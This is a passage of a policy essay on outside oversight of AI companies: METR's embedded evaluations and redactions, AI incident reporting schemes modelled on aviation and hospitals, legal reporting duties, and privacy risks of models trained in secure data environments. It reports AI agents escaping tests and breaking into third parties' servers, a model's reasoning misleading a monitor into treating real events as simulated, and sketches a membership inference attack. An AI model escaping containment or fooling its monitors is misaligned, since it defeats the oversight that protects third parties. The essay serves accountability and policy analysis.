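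A reader also cannot infer that the redacted material was embarrassing. Anthropic's explanation is plausible, because competitors would want evidence of what makes AI research faster. But the same explanation would cover most of the useful evidence on this subject, whatever the investigation found. Future assessments of AI research will probably have similar gaps unless somebody other than the company decides what has to stay secret.

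A trusted research environment has its own output checkers, whereas in METR's case Anthropic checked the outputs of an investigation into itself. A government-designated intermediary could do this checking without running the rest of the assessment. It would read the full report, hear the company's reasons for each redaction, and decide which redactions were justified. Its staff would need to understand the technology well enough to distinguish trade secrets from facts the company would simply rather not publish.

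A few weeks earlier, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had explained why this matters in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She argued that nobody yet has settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so an evaluator can't simply certify that a company is safe the way an accountant certifies its books. She wanted evaluators to publish as much evidence as possible, so that other scientists could judge it for themselves, rival companies could copy what worked, and everyone could tell which evaluators were good. She accepted that they couldn't do this perfectly while protecting companies' intellectual property, but the November assessment falls well short of her ideal.

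Privileged access can reveal things that a public document leaves out. In a public report in August, Anthropic described the boost that AI gave its research as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes METR's comparison of that report with the private version. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the private report's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was not false, but only someone who had read both versions could have known how close the estimate was to two.

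### Criticisms of the arrangements

When Amodei announced his plan, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not a meaningful check because it had too few staff, was too close to Anthropic socially, and had no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

The last objection is the hardest to answer. METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this affected its four-company pilot. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. A reader commented below METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. The new arrangements are a little better because Anthropic and OpenAI have announced them and would have to explain ending them, but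 that might not deter a company facing a seriously damaging report.

Social ties are also a fair concern. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. METR's refusal of company money doesn't address this, but its published work is somewhat reassuring. In May, METR (2026) criticised a section of an Anthropic risk report for analysing a staff survey poorly, including by counting a missing answer as a "no". It published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and explained the differences. But METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if they disagreed on something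 more important.

The strength of the staffing objection depends on the task. Two and a half people can't monitor a whole company, and METR's website lists only about 25 technical staff below its leadership. But small teams can find specific problems. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later did the same at OpenAI, with similar results. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so finding skilled people with no ties to the companies may now be harder than paying them.

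OpenAI's programme drew the most criticism for its narrow scope. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". Mowshowitz reported that former OpenAI safety researchers also found the conditions unacceptable. Transluce has said that its own access is not employee-like.

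OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was giving evaluators access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both sides have a point. METR can probably learn more about one training run from its checkpoints and transcripts than from months of reading Slack. But a narrow assessment could miss a problem that OpenAI hadn't thought to include, and employee-like access was supposed to help evaluators find such problems. OpenAI and Transluce plan a broader assessment in early 2027, which will better show whether the pilot was a first step or a retreat.

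### What real bank examiners can do

American bank examiners have legal powers that no embedded evaluator has. The National Bank Act lets federal examiners investigate all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. The bank can't choose its examiners, limit them to one department, or ask them to leave when the contract ends. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison. If examiners find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it, or remove its managers. Banks help pay for this oversight through compulsory fees, so they can't influence it by threatening to withhold money.

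The law restricts the examiners as well. They can be prosecuted for disclosing confidential information, and a senior examiner must wait a year before working for a bank they recently oversaw. Agencies keep most of their findings about individual banks secret, and a bank may not publish even its own rating. METR has more freedom to disclose its findings than a bank examiner does.

But a banking agency can keep its findings secret and still be effective, because it can act on them. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so its influence comes mostly from what it tells the public. A redaction therefore weakens METR far more than secrecy weakens a bank examiner. If a company could keep an evaluator's findings entirely private and was also free to ignore them, the evaluator would be little more than a consultant.

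Amodei seems to accept that voluntary arrangements are not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed legislation that would require leading AI companies to have evaluators inside them and let the government block risky training. Evaluators would then have a right to be there and an authority would be able to respond, which is much of what the comparison with banks currently lacks. The law would still have to settle who appoints the evaluators.

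### One company at a time

A law like this would probably be enough for the evaluator with the biology question, who could work inside the company and search its training data. OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and safeguards, but embedded evaluators could also work on biology questions.

It would be less help to the researcher studying deleted files. METR now has staff at, or agreements with, two of the leading companies, so it might notice the same fault at both. But each company shares its records in confidence and would object if METR used them to investigate a competitor. In the four-company pilot, METR wrote a private report for each company, asked it to approve any non-public information about itself, and then published a joint report written to avoid inviting comparisons between them. Cotra noted that sharing evidence privately between companies has proved very difficult.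 An evaluator who depends on each company's goodwill would find it hard to ask them all about their failures and compare the answers.

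## The case for a shared incident collector, public or industry-run

The researcher studying the deleted files would have an easier job if the three companies already reported their failures to the same place. American pilots, hospitals and offshore oil companies have for years reported mistakes and close calls to collectors, which look for patterns and publish the lessons without naming anyone. Some people who want a similar collector for AI favour a public body with no power to punish. Others favour an exchange run by the industry, which could start sooner and would know the technology better.

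Either collector would have to decide what to ask for. As of July 2025, there was no consensus on how to define an AI incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses a broad definition that covers both events that caused harm and near misses, which could have. Near misses may be more useful to collect than events that caused harm. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) argues that near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows what failed on one occasion.

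### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had expertise in aircraft but no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) takes reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics.

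Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official who also holds a pilot's licence, describes using it in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* Another radio call had drowned out part of a controller's instruction, and Accascina flew through the corner of some controlled airspace after mishearing "remain clear" as permission to enter. A report like that goes through these steps:

1. The pilot sends NASA an account of what happened, with a name and phone number on a detachable strip.
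2. Analysts read the account and can telephone the pilot if something is unclear.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and sends it back. It keeps no copy, so it no longer knows who filed the report.
4. Analysts remove other identifying details, such as the flight number, and can add the account to a public database. They warn the FAA about urgent hazards, and NASA publishes a monthly bulletin of lessons called *CALLBACK*.

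If the FAA hears about the mistake from somebody else, such as the controller, a pilot who filed within ten days can produce the strip. The FAA will then waive the fine or suspension, although it can still record a violation. The waiver doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a pilot whom the FAA has found in violation within the past five years can't use it.

The technology company TinyFish's newsletter, *what the evidence list actually defines*, puts the total at more than a million reports, with no reporter's identity ever exposed. The system has recently received roughly 100,000 reports a year, mostly from airline crews. Because reporting is voluntary, we can't use these numbers to tell how common a mistake is. A jump in reports about one runway could mean that the runway had become more confusing or that a local pilots' group had urged its members to file.

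### Hospitals and offshore wells

Hospitals worry more about lawsuits than about licences. A frank study of why a surgeon operated on the wrong knee would help other hospitals, but the patient's lawyer could also use it against the hospital. A 2005 American law lets the hospital send that study to a Patient Safety Organization (PSO), and courts generally can't then order anyone to hand it over or admit it as evidence. Anyone who leaks it can face a fine.

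PSOs are mostly private bodies, but a federal health agency has to list them before the protection applies. To qualify, an organisation must have patient safety as its main activity, employ qualified staff, and work with more than one healthcare provider. Health insurers can't apply. A listing lasts three years, and the agency can revoke it. This closely resembles how AI governance would use designation, since the government picks and polices the collectors but doesn't read the reports.

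The privilege protects a hospital's analysis of an error but not the underlying facts, so the patient's lawyer can still get the medical record. Its scope is also unclear. Florida's supreme court ruled in 2017 that hospitals could not use the law to withhold incident reports that the state already required them to make. A similar law for AI would presumably let courts obtain a coding agent's logs and protect only the company's analysis of what went wrong.

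The inspector general of the US health department reviewed the scheme in 2019 and found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a PSO. Nearly all of those found it valuable, and four in five said the feedback had helped to prevent future events. These results are encouraging, but they are the opinions of hospitals that had chosen the service, and the review did not measure whether fewer patients came to harm. Hospitals that stayed out mostly thought a PSO would duplicate their existing safety work, and doubts about the legal protection deterred some.

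The scheme did worse at combining information from different PSOs. They recorded events in different formats and did not have to send anything to the national database, which published its first figures in 2019, fourteen years after Congress passed the law. If each AI company could choose its own collector, the researcher with the deleted files might face the same delay.

Offshore drilling has an incident reporting system designed to keep the regulator from learning who reported. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the US offshore safety regulator wanted to hear about near misses, but companies had little reason to describe them to an agency that could fine them. So it arranged for the Bureau of Transportation Statistics, which is not a regulator, to run a system called SafeOCS. Companies and individual workers send reports to the bureau, its experts study them, and the regulator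 gets only combined findings. A statistics law forbids using the near-miss reports for enforcement, and a bureau employee who discloses who sent one can go to prison for up to five years.

Strong confidentiality did not by itself produce many reports. SafeOCS's voluntary program began with a handful of companies. From 2016 the bureau also received reports that the regulator required on failed well-control equipment, and more than a thousand of these arrived in 2017. An AI scheme that relied on confidentiality alone could start just as slowly as the voluntary program did.

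### What the AI industry has set up

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced that every member had signed an agreement to share safety information. The Forum's workshop slides, in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), list three subjects: exploitable flaws, threats to the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Deleted files fit none of these well. The exchanges are also confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much members share.

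The Forum separates this from incident reporting, which it defines as a formal, one-way notice to a government authority, and it plays no part in mandatory reports. It advises governments not to design sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report. Otherwise, a company that told its rivals about a flaw could also start a 72-hour reporting deadline.

MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government, launched an AI incident-sharing scheme in October 2024 with more than 15 organisations, including Microsoft, Intel and JPMorgan Chase. Anyone can submit an incident. MITRE removes the identifying details and considers contributors for membership, which gives them access to the protected collection. Requiring companies to contribute first is a sensible way to discourage those that only want to read about others' failures. But the scheme grew out of MITRE's catalogue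 of attacks on AI systems, so it is better suited to reporting attacks on a company's model than harm caused by the model.

The most ambitious industry plan is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which members of the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed in August 2026. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes it as a way to learn from incidents that companies now investigate privately, and says that no single vendor or part of the industry will control its findings.

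Suppose a member's coding agent breaks into a supplier's server. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the draft would require the member to warn the supplier as soon as possible and send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. The member would also have to publish a preliminary factual account within 30 days, where appropriate, and explain its repairs within 90. Cybersecurity Dive adds that the member would have to notify customers within 72 hours if there was a credible chance that their data had been exposed. The member would also have to keep the agent's prompts, actions and permissions as evidence. It could not avoid reporting by saying it thought the server was a simulation.

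SAFE would then look for failures that recur across members and recommend ways to prevent them. If several agents had reached real systems from tests that should have been sealed off, it might advise blocking internet access by default. It could also publish tests for other companies to run on their own agents. Campus Technology's *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) notes that reviews would check whether a cloud or tool provider had undermined a safeguard the company relied on. Checking this might solve the deleted-files case, since the three companies could have shared a faulty tool without knowing it.

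Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina objects that this leaves SAFE without its most important part, since pilots trust ASRS partly because it is run by a public body with no commercial interest. Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that SAFE follows the NASA model, with the software that runs an agent serving as the flight recorder, but this mixes up two systems. ASRS relies on what people choose to report, while flight recorders mainly serve accident investigators, who have legal powers to seize evidence. SAFE asks for the kind of evidence a flight recorder provides, but has no more authority to obtain it than ASRS has.

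The alliance had more than 120 members in August, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three have been planning their own safety standards body, without government oversight, for launch by early 2027. An exchange without them would still receive reports from the many businesses that build products on their models, but not from the people who can examine the internals of those models.

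SAFE does not appear to have started collecting reports. The Open Secure AI Alliance moved under the Linux Foundation on 2 September, and its website, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still listed SAFE as a request for comments at about that time. No later launch announcement has surfaced.

### Proposals for a public collector

Proposals for a government collector are older. In 2024, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued for a federal system that combined mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. The same year, Joe O'Brien and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a clearinghouse for information about dangerous capabilities instead of failures. If an evaluator found that a new model could break into hospital software, the clearinghouse would tell the agencies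 and companies that could fix the software before criminals had an equally capable model.

Outside researchers who find a flaw in an AI system often tell only one developer, although the same flaw affects several. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass a standard report to everyone affected. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the competing terms for AI incidents and set out a path towards federal reporting.

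The White House has since moved faster than Congress. In October 2026 its Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up after agents from several companies broke out of tests, said developers must report incidents immediately. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to set up the reporting process (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

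The next day NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA published voluntary guidance on incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer explains that the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions without instruction that compromise the limits its operator had set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Tricking an agent with a malicious prompt does not count, because then a person caused the misbehaviour. Developers can report both control incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

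None of this is much like NASA's system yet. A defence official is designing the process, one of the recipients is an intelligence agency, and the task force began with a threat. NIST comes closest to NASA's role because it sets standards and does not enforce them. But PBS News reported in November that the White House had asked staff at the government's AI testing centre to report informally to one of its offices, so a company might wonder who would see what it disclosed.

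### What companies must report by law

No federal law clearly requires AI companies to report when an agent breaks out of its limits, according to Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*. Three states and the European Union have their own rules:

| Scheme | What a company must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
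| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Essentially the same incidents | 72 hours |
| European Union | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | Without undue delay |
| SAFE (proposed and voluntary) | Unauthorised access, breaches of confidential information, some near misses | Four business days |

The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the reporting deadlines. Most of California's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe. One covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. State officials said that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Fischer and Presta found that no breakout so far had clearly met the threshold.

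The European rule is broader but vague. It covers death, serious damage to property, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights, and non-binding guidance from the European Commission adds cybersecurity breaches. The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories two to fifteen days to make a first report, depending on the harm. OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, although it may not have had to. The office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The investigation may have been justified, but it could discourage companies from reporting borderline cases.

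GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of serious incidents and a duty to share the lessons across the industry, which current European rules don't impose. Without that duty, a regulator can know about a fault at one company and not warn another that is about to repeat it.

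Probably none of the schemes in the table would cover the deleted files. Nobody died, and the coding agent had permission to edit the files it deleted, so it did not break into anything. The federal guidance covers training and testing, while these failures happened to paying customers. Most of the current effort is going into security incidents, partly because agents that hack companies are alarming and partly because security officials already know how to handle reports. Failures like the researcher's are more ordinary and probably more common.

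### Why companies keep quiet

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms drawn largely from news reports, is the longest-running attempt to collect AI failures. Its founder, Sean McGregor, began work on it in 2018 and expected companies and governments to build their own collections and share them. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) admits that eight years later this has mostly not happened.

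McGregor gives a legal explanation for the companies' behavior. A person who sues for damages has to establish a harm, and an incident record documents one. The more honestly a company records the causes, the more the record helps the plaintiff if a court orders its disclosure. This fear has grown since March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Companies do collect complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information without describing anything as a harm.

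Governments have held back for a political reason. Everyone gains when an agency collects reports of security flaws, whereas reports of harm can increase the liability of powerful companies. McGregor therefore advises governments to start with security incidents and add others later. McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This is realistic, and a company that did it would probably build safer products, but its competitors and the researcher would learn nothing from its incidents.

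SAFE's organisers are more hopeful. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", and cybersecurity firms do often share information about attacks, though usually as the victims. A company that reports its own agent is disclosing harm it did to somebody else, and SAFE offers no legal protection for such reports.

### What immunity is worth when nobody is watching

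Justin Philip Flores, a reader, raised two objections below Accascina's article. First, pilots report because doing so gives them limited immunity, and lawmakers would find it hard to offer the same to AI companies after a summer of escapes. Second, air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray without a report from the pilot, whereas the public learned about the AI escapes only when the companies chose to disclose them. Accascina called this a very good point and replied that SAFE would at least provide a common record where none exists.

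The two objections amount to one. Immunity is valuable only to those who might get caught. Let *p* be the chance that the regulator would learn of a mistake without a report, and *S* the penalty that filing one would remove. Let *r* be the extra chance that the report itself ends up in court or in the press, and *L* the resulting loss. Leaving aside goodwill, filing is worthwhile when *p* × *S* is greater than *r* × *L*.

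In an invented example, a pilot who strays into controlled airspace has a 30% chance (*p*) of being found out and faces a 60-day suspension, so immunity saves the pilot an expected 18 days of suspension. NASA has returned the identification strip, so *r* is close to zero and filing is an easy decision. If controllers had no radar and *p* were also zero, the immunity would have no value.

Suppose an AI company finds in its logs that an agent tried to get around a safeguard. The regulator has a 5% chance of finding out and would fine the company $1 million, so immunity is worth $50,000 on average. If the company files a report, and the report has a 2% chance of reaching a court, where it would cost the company $10 million, filing costs $200,000 on average. The company is better off not reporting, even with full immunity from the regulator.

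A privilege like the one for hospitals could bring *r* close to zero. A company would then gain from filing, but only by about $50,000. Raising the chance of discovery to 50% would make the immunity worth $500,000, enough to outweigh the risk of a lawsuit even without the privilege. The figures are arbitrary, but they suggest that a government offering immunity should put at least as much effort into finding unreported incidents as into the immunity itself.

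The White House has begun to consider the first half of this. In November the task force urged agencies to cap companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months or more, according to an anonymous official quoted in 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), a story on a Chinese financial news site. The reasoning was that old standards for punishing cybersecurity failures discourage companies from sharing information. A cap would encourage reporting only if agencies denied it to companies that didn't report. It also wouldn't prevent lawsuits by customers or state governments, which McGregor thinks companies fear most. GovAI more cautiously recommends piloting legal protection for candid, early reports to see whether it works.

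### Who could act as the radar

Some AI failures are visible. When an agent breaks into another organisation, the victim may notice first. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by OpenAI's agents five days before OpenAI announced it. Flores also cites an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba whose escape set off a cloud firewall. The engineers took it for an ordinary attack and only later traced it to their own training run.

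Cloud companies and victims could therefore do part of the controllers' job if they had somewhere to report what they saw and could tell whose agent it was. GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer and rules on which records the developer must keep. SAFE would take reports from cloud providers and independent researchers as well as AI companies, which is one of the best features of the draft.

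Outsiders can't see when an agent tries to get past a security control and gives up. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects SAFE to gain most from these near misses. They leave no victim to complain, so the only evidence is in the company's logs, and somebody has to look there. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's disclosure in July, other developers looked and found similar incidents that nobody had noticed. In June, a duty to report incidents would have produced nothing from those developers unless it also required them to search for incidents.

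Employees are another source of reports, as aviation shows. Individual pilots can report to ASRS without their airline's permission, whereas SAFE would take reports from organisations, so a report would probably pass through managers and lawyers first. An engineer at an AI company has no licence to lose, so immunity from a regulator would mean little to them. They would need protection from their employer, which a collector could provide by returning the engineer's name and keeping only the account, as NASA does with ASRS reports.

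Some failures happen where no AI company can observe them. Matias and Zhang cite University of Toronto research showing that freely available models running on local computers could power a worm that changes its tactics as it spreads. The developer of such a model has no logs of how people use it, so only victims and researchers could report these cases. A collector limited to the leading companies would miss them.

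### A private exchange with public protection

Companies can set up an industry exchange quickly, as SAFE's drafters did a week after the alliance launched, and its members understand the systems that failed. But only a government can grant immunity or keep a report out of court, and companies hesitate to tell a government what went wrong.

The hospital scheme suggests a compromise. The government could leave collection to a private exchange but grant legal privilege only to exchanges on an official list. To get on the list, an exchange would have to accept reports from individuals, use a common format and publish what it learned. The companies it collects from could not control it, much as an insurer can't run a PSO. SAFE, a university or a nonprofit could apply. Listing only one or two exchanges would avoid the hospitals' problem of dozens of collectors taking years to combine their data.

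The duty to publish would need careful wording. SAFE's draft allows publication where appropriate, and Accascina worries that a company's embarrassment will quietly be treated as a safety risk. Accascina would keep individual reports confidential and make the lessons public by default, with narrow, time-limited exceptions that someone other than the company can review. Some exceptions are justified because a description of how an agent escaped may help someone else's agent do the same.

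A listed AI exchange would also have to keep the model version, which the researcher needs to match the three sets of records, and control who could see it. NASA, by contrast, can discard a pilot's name because the lesson about a confusing radio call is the same whoever heard it.

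## What changes when the protected thing is a model

Trusted research environments, linkage agencies and hospital reporting schemes have rules written for records about people, and a record does nothing until somebody reads it. An AI model is harder to safeguard because it can contain people's records and can also act. In the summer of 2026, several models broke into third parties' computers while evaluators were testing the models. An intermediary for AI would have to work out which of these rules would still provide protection.

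### Models that remember their training data

A researcher who trains a model inside a trusted research environment (TRE) usually wants to take it out so that other scientists can check it. But the model may carry details of individuals out with it. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues explain in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* that output checkers rarely worry about the coefficients of an ordinary regression, because they summarise everyone in the data at once and adding one more person changes all of them. A trained model is also a set of numbers estimated from everyone, but it may contain millions of them, whereas a very large regression has a hundred or so. That leaves room for details of individuals, and a few kinds of model store some of the original records outright.

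Membership inference, the best-known way to exploit this, tries to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Suppose a clinic for a stigmatised disease trains a model on its patients, and an attacker who knows a neighbour's medical history wants to find out whether the neighbour went there. The attacker enters the history and checks how confident the model is in the right answer, because models tend to be more confident about records they trained on.

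To judge what counts as suspiciously confident, the attacker trains many similar models, half with the neighbour's record and half without it. Suppose 40% of the first group and 1% of the second show confidence above 90%. If the clinic's model does too, the odds that the neighbour was a patient rise fortyfold. An attacker who initially put the chance at 10% (odds of 1 to 9) would now put it at about 82% (odds of 40 to 9).

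How much this matters depends on the dataset. Finding out that someone is in the clinic's data reveals a diagnosis, but finding out that they are in a dataset covering nearly everyone in England reveals almost nothing. With the larger dataset, the greater worry is attribute inference, in which an attacker who knows most of someone's record uses the model to fill in the rest.

TREs had no good way to check for any of this. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) drew on interviews with staff at 14 British and six foreign TREs and found that they relied on manual checks that were probably not fit for purpose. GRAIMATTER, an eight-month British project, then tried to develop better checks, and Jefferson and colleagues published the results in *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* (2022).

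Reel, Cole and Jefferson summarise the project's recommendations. Researchers should say in their application that they plan to train a model, so that the people approving the application can weigh the risk. They should use versions of the training software that limit the settings most likely to make a model memorise data about individuals. Before a model leaves the TRE, TRE staff should attack it as an outside hacker would. Some models may be unsafe to release and need other controls. The recommendations also include new training courses for researchers, TRE staff and ethics boards.

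*Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) describes the software for these simulated attacks. The software assumes the worst case, because a TRE can't control what attacks people invent after a release. It gives the simulated attacker the exact split between the records that trained the model and the records held back, which a real attacker would hardly ever have. For attribute inference, it compares how often the attack fills in a missing value correctly in each group. If the attack succeeded for 12% of the training records and 8% of the others, the ratio would be 1.5. A ratio above 1 means that the model reveals something about its training data beyond general medical knowledge.

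A model can pass a test for leaked training records even when some have leaked. In *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) imagine a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand. With 1,000 training records, one false alarm is normal, and four or more would occur by chance about 2% of the time. A checker who saw three flags could reasonably attribute them to chance, even if two of the records had really leaked. Yet draft guidelines published by the European Data Protection Board in July 2026 would treat a model as anonymous only if the risk was insignificant for every individual. Brännvall and colleagues want testers to try their methods first on cases where they already know the answer, and to state the smallest leak they could detect.

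*Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data* explains that a model that leaks its training data may itself count as personal data, in which case data protection law continues to apply after the model leaves the research environment. Mistakes are also hard to correct once a model's weights have been released, because nobody can recall the file the way an owner can shut down a model that people query over the internet.

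### The dispute over Foresight

Foresight, the best-known British attempt to train a large model inside a secure environment, stalled before anyone asked to take anything out. The model predicts what will happen to a patient next from their medical history, much as autocomplete predicts the next word. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it in NHS England's secure environment on the records of about 57 million people, with identifying details removed. The records cover more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*.

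The project's supporters announced it in May 2025, hoping it could identify groups at high risk of events such as heart attacks early enough to help. In the British Heart Foundation's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, they stressed that the model and data stayed under strict NHS control, that the approval process had been rigorous, and that members of the public had helped approve and shape the research.

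Groups representing family doctors objected within a month. GP practices had supplied the data for research on Covid-19, and the British Medical Association said it had not known the data was being used to train an AI model, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. The Royal College of GPs (RCGP, 2025) warned that patients needed to trust that their records would not be used beyond what they had permitted. NHS England defended its controls but paused the project while its data protection officer reviewed it.

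The government said the project had followed the agreed route. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2025), the health minister Baroness Merron listed eight reviews of the data sharing agreement by an independent advisory group. Each project under the agreement also needed approval from an oversight board, including the consent of its NHS representative. But the last review took place in November 2022, and the privacy group medConfidential (2025) says Foresight began in 2023. If that is right, the advisers never considered a generative model when they reviewed the agreement.

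medConfidential complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, that NHS England could not show it had met its own obligations when it made the decision. The ICO's conclusions are known mainly through medConfidential, which is hardly neutral. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that the ICO held NHS England legally responsible for the data, and not Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), whose data science centre had arranged the researchers' access. The group disputes this because a paper that the researchers released in August 2026 tells people who want the data to contact HDR UK's centre first. A contact address is thin evidence of who made the decisions. The ICO has not cleared the matter up, and in September 2025 it withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight from someone who had asked for it, according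 to ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025).

According to the August paper, as medConfidential quotes it, the researchers had trained several versions of the model and run their first evaluations, but had not yet asked to export any results when NHS England paused the work. medConfidential reasonably asks what the confident claims in the 2025 press release were based on. The project was still on hold when medConfidential wrote about it in 2026.

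None of the parties alleges that Foresight leaked a patient's record. The secure environment appears to have contained the model, and the dispute was about whether anyone had permission to build it. A similar dispute could easily arise over AI incident records. If a researcher receives users' conversations to find out why coding agents deleted files, and then trains a fault detector on them, the users and the companies may object as the doctors did. An intermediary should therefore require applicants to say whether they intend to train anything on the data, and should not treat permission to read it as permission to train on it.

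There is some agreement that such models should not be released afterwards. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) argues that researchers should test a model inside the environment and take out only what they learn, such as which patients do better on a particular drug. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute, an independent scientist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the development of a generative AI model*, called privacy in powerful health models an unsolved problem and thought they should remain under NHS control. Keeping the model inside restricts a safety evaluator less than a hospital, because the evaluator mostly needs an answer and has no use for the model afterwards.

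### Exports with nothing to count

A health researcher's output is usually a table or a graph, which a checker can search for any number that describes too few people. An AI evaluator would often want to export a transcript, the record of everything a model received, wrote and did during a test. A checker can't review a transcript the same way, because a single sentence might contain a customer's name, a working password or a step in making a pathogen, and the checker has to understand the sentence to notice.

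Transcripts are also very long. In the Claude incidents described below, the model actively worked for 10 to 34 hours in a single run. Two people could not read many such transcripts closely, so software would have to do most of the checking. Anthropic did this when it searched its own records for similar incidents. A first scan of about 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those.

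The same investigation exposed two weaknesses in the method. An earlier automated search had missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained an incident. When Anthropic tested new monitoring software on the known cases, one model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the events as simulated, so it raised no alarm. This second problem doesn't arise with a table of patient numbers, because the table contains no reasoning that could mislead a checker.

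Anthropic published one of these transcripts with light redactions and initially withheld the others to protect the organisations its models had attacked. An intermediary could set roughly similar limits. It could release scores and written judgements after an ordinary check, and short extracts once two people had approved them. Full transcripts would stay inside, where auditors could read them.

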